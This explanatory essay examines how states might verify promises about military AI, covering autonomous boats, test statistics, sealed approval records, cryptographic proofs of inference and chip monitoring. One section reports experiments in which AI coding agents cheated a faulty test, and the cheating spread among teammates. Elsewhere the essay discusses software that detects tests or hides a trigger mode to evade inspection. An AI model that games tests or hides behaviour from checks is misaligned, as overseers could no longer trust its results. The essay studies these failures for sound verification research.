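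Even full access to the boat would not be enough to predict how it will act. Much of its software may be a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. Engineers can copy all these numbers and still not know what the network will do in every situation. The owner usually doesn't know either, so the promise may be made in good faith and still turn out to be wrong.

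The ranking is not strict. Inspectors can identify a computer file exactly, but no record can prove that an officer thought before pressing a button. In general, though, a rival needs more help from the owner and gets less certainty as it moves from verifying a shot to verifying a promise about the future.

### What the outside of a machine does not show

A remotely steered boat and an autonomous one can have the same hull, cameras, gun and radio. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, pointed out that if a remotely controlled weapon can already find and track targets, its owner could make it fully autonomous by "throwing a (software) switch". They wrote the paper for ICRAC, a group of researchers who want limits on military robots. They thought a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to verify, because most such vehicles have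 no room for people. But they considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and they expected states to reject any attempt as far too intrusive.

Nuclear inspectors once had a similar problem, because the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. Autonomy has no physical signature that an instrument could measure. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but according to the paper, their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

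Software can also change after the inspector leaves. The owner of a fleet of autonomous boats could send all of them new software by radio overnight. An inspector who counts missiles in their silos, by contrast, can expect most of them to be there a few days later, and moving them takes lorries and cranes that a satellite can photograph.

Learned systems are also brittle, so their behaviour can change in unfamiliar conditions even when their code has not. A satellite is more predictable because gravity determines its path until it fires its engine. Observers have no comparable law for predicting how a neural network will behave in fog from how it behaved in clear weather.

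### Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone

Political scientists have studied the closely related problem of telling a weapon from a civilian product made with the same technology. Vaynman and Volpe argue in their 2023 article *Dual Use Deception* that two features of a technology determine how hard it is to control by agreement.

How hard a technology is to verify depends partly on its distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. This depends on what the equipment looks like, whether factories make both versions in the same way, whether owners deploy them differently, and how quickly one can become the other. Verification also depends on integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology are likely to learn secrets about other weapons and industries.

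Battleships were widely used, but their heavy armour and large guns made them easy to recognise, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could limit them without inspections. Civilian and military nuclear work is harder to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors therefore had to go inside. But nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of a country's armed forces, so inspectors could learn little about those forces there. When West German officials discussed inspections in 1967, they worried about industrial espionage in the nuclear industry and did not mention wider military risks.

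The worst case is a technology that is both hard to distinguish and widely used, which Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". Rivals need intrusive inspections to detect cheating, but cannot accept them because of what else the inspectors would see. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it opposed a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons because many ordinary space systems could attack a satellite and inspecting them would expose sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe reviewed 24 military technologies and found that agreements had failed for almost every one in the dead zone, including modern drones and cyber weapons.

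They expect AI to be hard to verify too, because any sign of a system's purpose would lie inside its code, and the same methods will run through much of a modern army and economy. This is a forecast, and the theory concerns limits on weapons, which require more checking than most confidence-building measures do. But the reasoning also applies to remote and autonomous control. A navy could prove that its boats never fire by themselves only by opening up their control software. It may use the same software for much else, so proving compliance could expose secrets well beyond the boats themselves.

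### How many tests would be enough?

If a rival cannot read a system's future behaviour from its code, it could ask for test results instead. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is below p must run enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

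(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. The table assumes that each trial is a ten-minute encounter between one autonomous boat and another vessel, and that the tests run day and night.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time for one boat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days |
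| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 57 years |

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is not very reassuring. If each boat in a fleet of 100 met ten vessels a day, the fleet would have 1,000 encounters daily and about one failure every ten days. The test is also hard to pass. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target, would still have about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. After one failure, testers would need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same conclusion.

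A navy could test more encounters by using more boats or a simulator, which might run millions in a night. But the software may behave differently at sea than in the simulator, and a rival's trust in the results would depend partly on who built the simulator.

The calculation also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the situations the boat will meet, and nobody has a representative sample of future crises to test on. Thirty thousand runs across the same calm bay are weak evidence of how the boat would behave in a storm, or when a frightened crew is trying to ram it.

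Strictly, a test result covers only the version tested. Engineers who change how a map appears on the operator's screen can argue that collision avoidance still works as before. But retraining the neural network changes thousands or millions of its numbers together, so they can no longer point to a part that is sure to behave as it did. A navy that retrains its boats' networks every month could never finish a seven-month test on a single version.

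Random trials are also unlikely to expose deliberate cheating. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A state could do the same with an armed boat, or give it a hidden mode that starts only on a secret command, and the boat would pass any number of ordinary trials.

### Agents that cheat in company

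A system may also behave differently around other AI systems, so testing one agent can be misleading even if its software and surroundings stay the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code could not pass. An agent could fail honestly, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code designed to fool the test.

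When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Agents running the same model in teams could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. Among those who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. When Vaid added an AI reviewer, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped, but much less after a cheat had been accepted into the record.

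These results come only from programming problems with one faulty test each, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The habit largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Models also differed, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Nobody has shown that military drones would pick up forbidden shortcuts from one another in this way.

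Still, the experiments undermine the assumption that agents fail independently. If one agent's failure makes its neighbours more likely to fail, 30,000 trials of a single agent without a failure cannot establish an upper limit on a swarm's failure rate. Testers would have to run the whole swarm, and each run would count as only one trial.

Small changes in instructions also changed how agents behaved. In one experiment, 4 of 68 agents cheated when working from an empty record. When Vaid added a sentence telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. A rival that verified every parameter in a model, but not its owner's instructions, could therefore badly mispredict its behaviour.

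### Sealing the record of an approval

Since inspectors could not rule out a hidden autonomous mode, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking after an attack whether a person had approved it. Their method relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anybody later alters the file even slightly, the code no longer matches.

The operator's console would record the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. The operator and the responsible commander would each have a physical key that identified them. The state would keep this recording, and a sealed device beside the console would store only its hash code and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because everybody would know its design. A second box on the weapon would record when the weapon fired and receive the code from the console by radio.

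Inspectors from an international body would collect the hashes on regular visits. The hashes alone would not reveal tactics or equipment. If another state later claimed that the weapon had acted by itself, the owner could hand over the recording, perhaps with parts withheld, and the inspectors could compare it with the stored hash. The recording would also have to show that the command came before the shot.

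A matching hash would prove that the recording existed at the time and had not been changed since, and would show that the weapon had been in contact with that console. It would not prove that the recorded scene was genuine, because a staged one can be hashed just as securely. It also could not show good judgement, because an officer who approves every suggestion within two seconds leaves much the same record as one who studies the target. Gubrud and Altmann wanted commanders to have enough information to decide without relying on the machine's assessment, but their boxes could not verify that commanders had it.

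The boxes are even weaker evidence that a shot was an accident. A missing approval code would show that no order passed through the registered console, but a government could have sent one another way.

Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that records, routine inspections and intelligence would together be enough to deter cheating. This is plausible for a large programme of new weapons, which would need field trials that other states might notice. It is less convincing for a hidden mode in a weapon already in service, because a government could do much of the testing in a simulator.

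### Proving which model ran

Much of the recent work on identifying software has a commercial purpose. A company that pays for access to an advanced AI model cannot see whether the provider has switched to a cheaper one. A government trying to check a rival's AI system has the same problem, but the stakes are higher and there is less goodwill between the two sides.

The simplest check is to repeat the calculation. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, and the small errors this creates depend on the order in which the chip adds the numbers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that these errors, usually treated as noise, nearly always repeat exactly if the model, software versions, type of chip and a few other settings stay the same. The errors therefore work as a fingerprint of the whole system. An emulator on an ordinary processor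 reproduced the results of several kinds of NVIDIA chip down to the last digit.

To repeat a calculation, however, the checker needs the model. *DiFR* (2025), a statistical method that tolerates small differences in rounding, also relies on a trusted copy of the model. No navy would give a rival its targeting software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the check on a small group of computers that both sides have secured. The owner would load its model onto these computers, which would release only the result of the check.

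With zero-knowledge proofs, the owner does not have to hand over the model. The owner first publishes a commitment, a code that ties the owner to one model without revealing it. For each answer, the owner's computer produces a mathematical proof that the committed model generated it. The main difficulty has been computing time. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers set in training). The paper's protocol needs only milliseconds but produces a much larger proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) aims at models as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

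*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that works alongside ordinary commercial software and also commits the provider to its hidden instructions. That addition is important because a single sentence made such a large difference in Vaid's experiments. A proof for a small model took about seven and a half minutes to produce, and an ordinary processor could check proofs of that size in about 10 milliseconds.

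To save time, the system checks only a random sample of the calculation. Its default setting would let a provider skip just under half the work, or replace just under half the words of an answer, and still pass. This check would catch a company that substitutes a cheaper model for the whole job, but a military rival would worry about a single altered decision, which a sample could easily miss. Lowering the tolerance from half to a tenth makes each proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

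A more basic problem is that the proof does not link the model to the weapon. Song states that it shows the provider holds a valid calculation, but not which machine carried it out. A navy could run the declared model to produce the proof while its boat ran a different program. To rule this out, inspectors would have to examine the boat's wiring as well as the proof. Even a perfect proof of which model ran would not show how that model will behave in future.

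### Counting chips

Advanced AI models also need large amounts of hardware, which is easier to find than software. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies Vaynman and Volpe's ideas to advanced AI and places it between the easy and hard cases, because a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a physical object.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking what such clusters do. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Each could in principle work alone, so a cheat would have to defeat them all. The technical methods need much more development before they could resist a determined state. The human ones could start sooner, but they depend on how loyal people are to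 their government.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least ready. Meters built into chips might take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely. Some software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95% accuracy, but only when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to disguise the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to defeat such checks.

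Clusters of AI chips can also be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect enforcement to fail first at finding these clusters as AI needs less hardware. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. One effort to map the largest sites from public sources located only 15% of the world's 20 million or so advanced AI chips.

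Verification methods designed for large-scale computing would miss most of the dangers that confidence-building measures address. Baker and colleagues cover activities that use thousands of chips for months, and they acknowledge that much smaller systems may be enough for narrow military tasks. An autonomous boat can steer with a few processors. Monitoring a data centre might reveal that a navy had trained a very large model there, but not whether the navy had later put a smaller version on a boat and allowed it to fire.

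### Testing on site and proving the code

Inspectors could instead test a boat in person. To make cheating harder, they could pick one at random from the fleet, choose the weather and obstacles themselves, and jam its radio link without warning. This would be much stronger evidence than a demonstration the host had arranged. It would show how that boat, with that software, behaved in those conditions.

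The Stockholm rules of 1986 allowed inspections of up to 48 hours. At ten minutes a trial, inspectors could test an AI-controlled boat in fewer than 300 encounters. Even if it handled every one correctly, they could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 100. The owner could also load special software before the visit and remove it afterwards, unless the inspectors had a reliable way to compare versions. Inspectors who chose their own obstacles would also learn what confuses the boat.

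Confidential testing might reduce that last problem. Some modern chips can run one party's secret test on another party's secret model and release only the result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, but they expect hackers to be able to break the current versions. Even a secure version would test only the software, not how it behaves on a boat at sea.

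A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration that a program meets a written specification. A computer can check the proof line by line and, unlike a test, it can cover every possible input. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used such methods on the software of an uncrewed helicopter. Hackers who started with control of one part of the helicopter's computer could not break into the rest.

Proofs about AI behaviour are limited by what engineers can specify. They can define in mathematics what it means for a program to keep within its own memory, but nobody can write a complete definition of a fishing boat as it appears to a camera. A proof is therefore most useful for a small program that sits between the AI and the gun. Engineers could prove that this program never passes on a command to fire without a valid approval code, whatever the neural network recommends, and a rival could check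 the proof without seeing the network.

The rival would still have to confirm that the boat was running the proven program and that no second wire led to the gun. The owner could also generate approval codes automatically. Combining a proven gate with Gubrud and Altmann's boxes and an inspection of the firing circuit would probably give the best available support for a promise that a weapon will not fire by itself, but a navy would have to let foreigners take apart one of its weapons.

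### Judging conduct instead of code

Many confidence-building measures do not need any of this, because they concern conduct that other states can see. Vaynman and Volpe similarly advise governments to manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities for technologies in the dead zone. Other states then need to observe only the effects of an action, but Vaynman and Volpe warn that a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

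With this approach, states can still verify most of the measures for encounters at sea and in the air. Collision rules, standard radio replies, signals for a lost link, limits on approaching warships, and zones that uncrewed craft stay out of all concern things that a foreign crew can see or hear. A neighbour can also check a notice of an exercise by seeing whether, for example, forty boats appear on the announced day. Other states can check much of an incident notice too, including a drone's position, its course and whether it stops when its owner says it will.

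Observation also provides some of the evidence that testing cannot. If foreign crews recorded 3,000 unselected encounters with a navy's autonomous boats and saw no failure, they could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000 in similar conditions. Collecting these observations would cost them almost nothing, and the boats' owner could not choose the weather for the encounters. A software update or a crisis could still make the record misleading, but crews would start to notice new behaviour within weeks.

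States can sometimes replace a promise about software with one about conduct. A rival cannot check that a human approves every shot, but it can see whether uncrewed boats ever fire first. It can also count border crossings, even though it cannot verify that a navy's software respects the border. A promise about conduct is narrower and leaves the owner free to use as much autonomy as it likes, which may be why states would accept it.

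Some promises about military AI concern behaviour that other states cannot observe. A rival cannot see whether a cyber agent stays within its orders on somebody else's network, or how much an intelligence analyst relied on a language model. The most serious case is the promise the United States and China made in 2024 that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. A launch would be visible, but by then it would be too late to ask whether a person or an AI system had decided on it.
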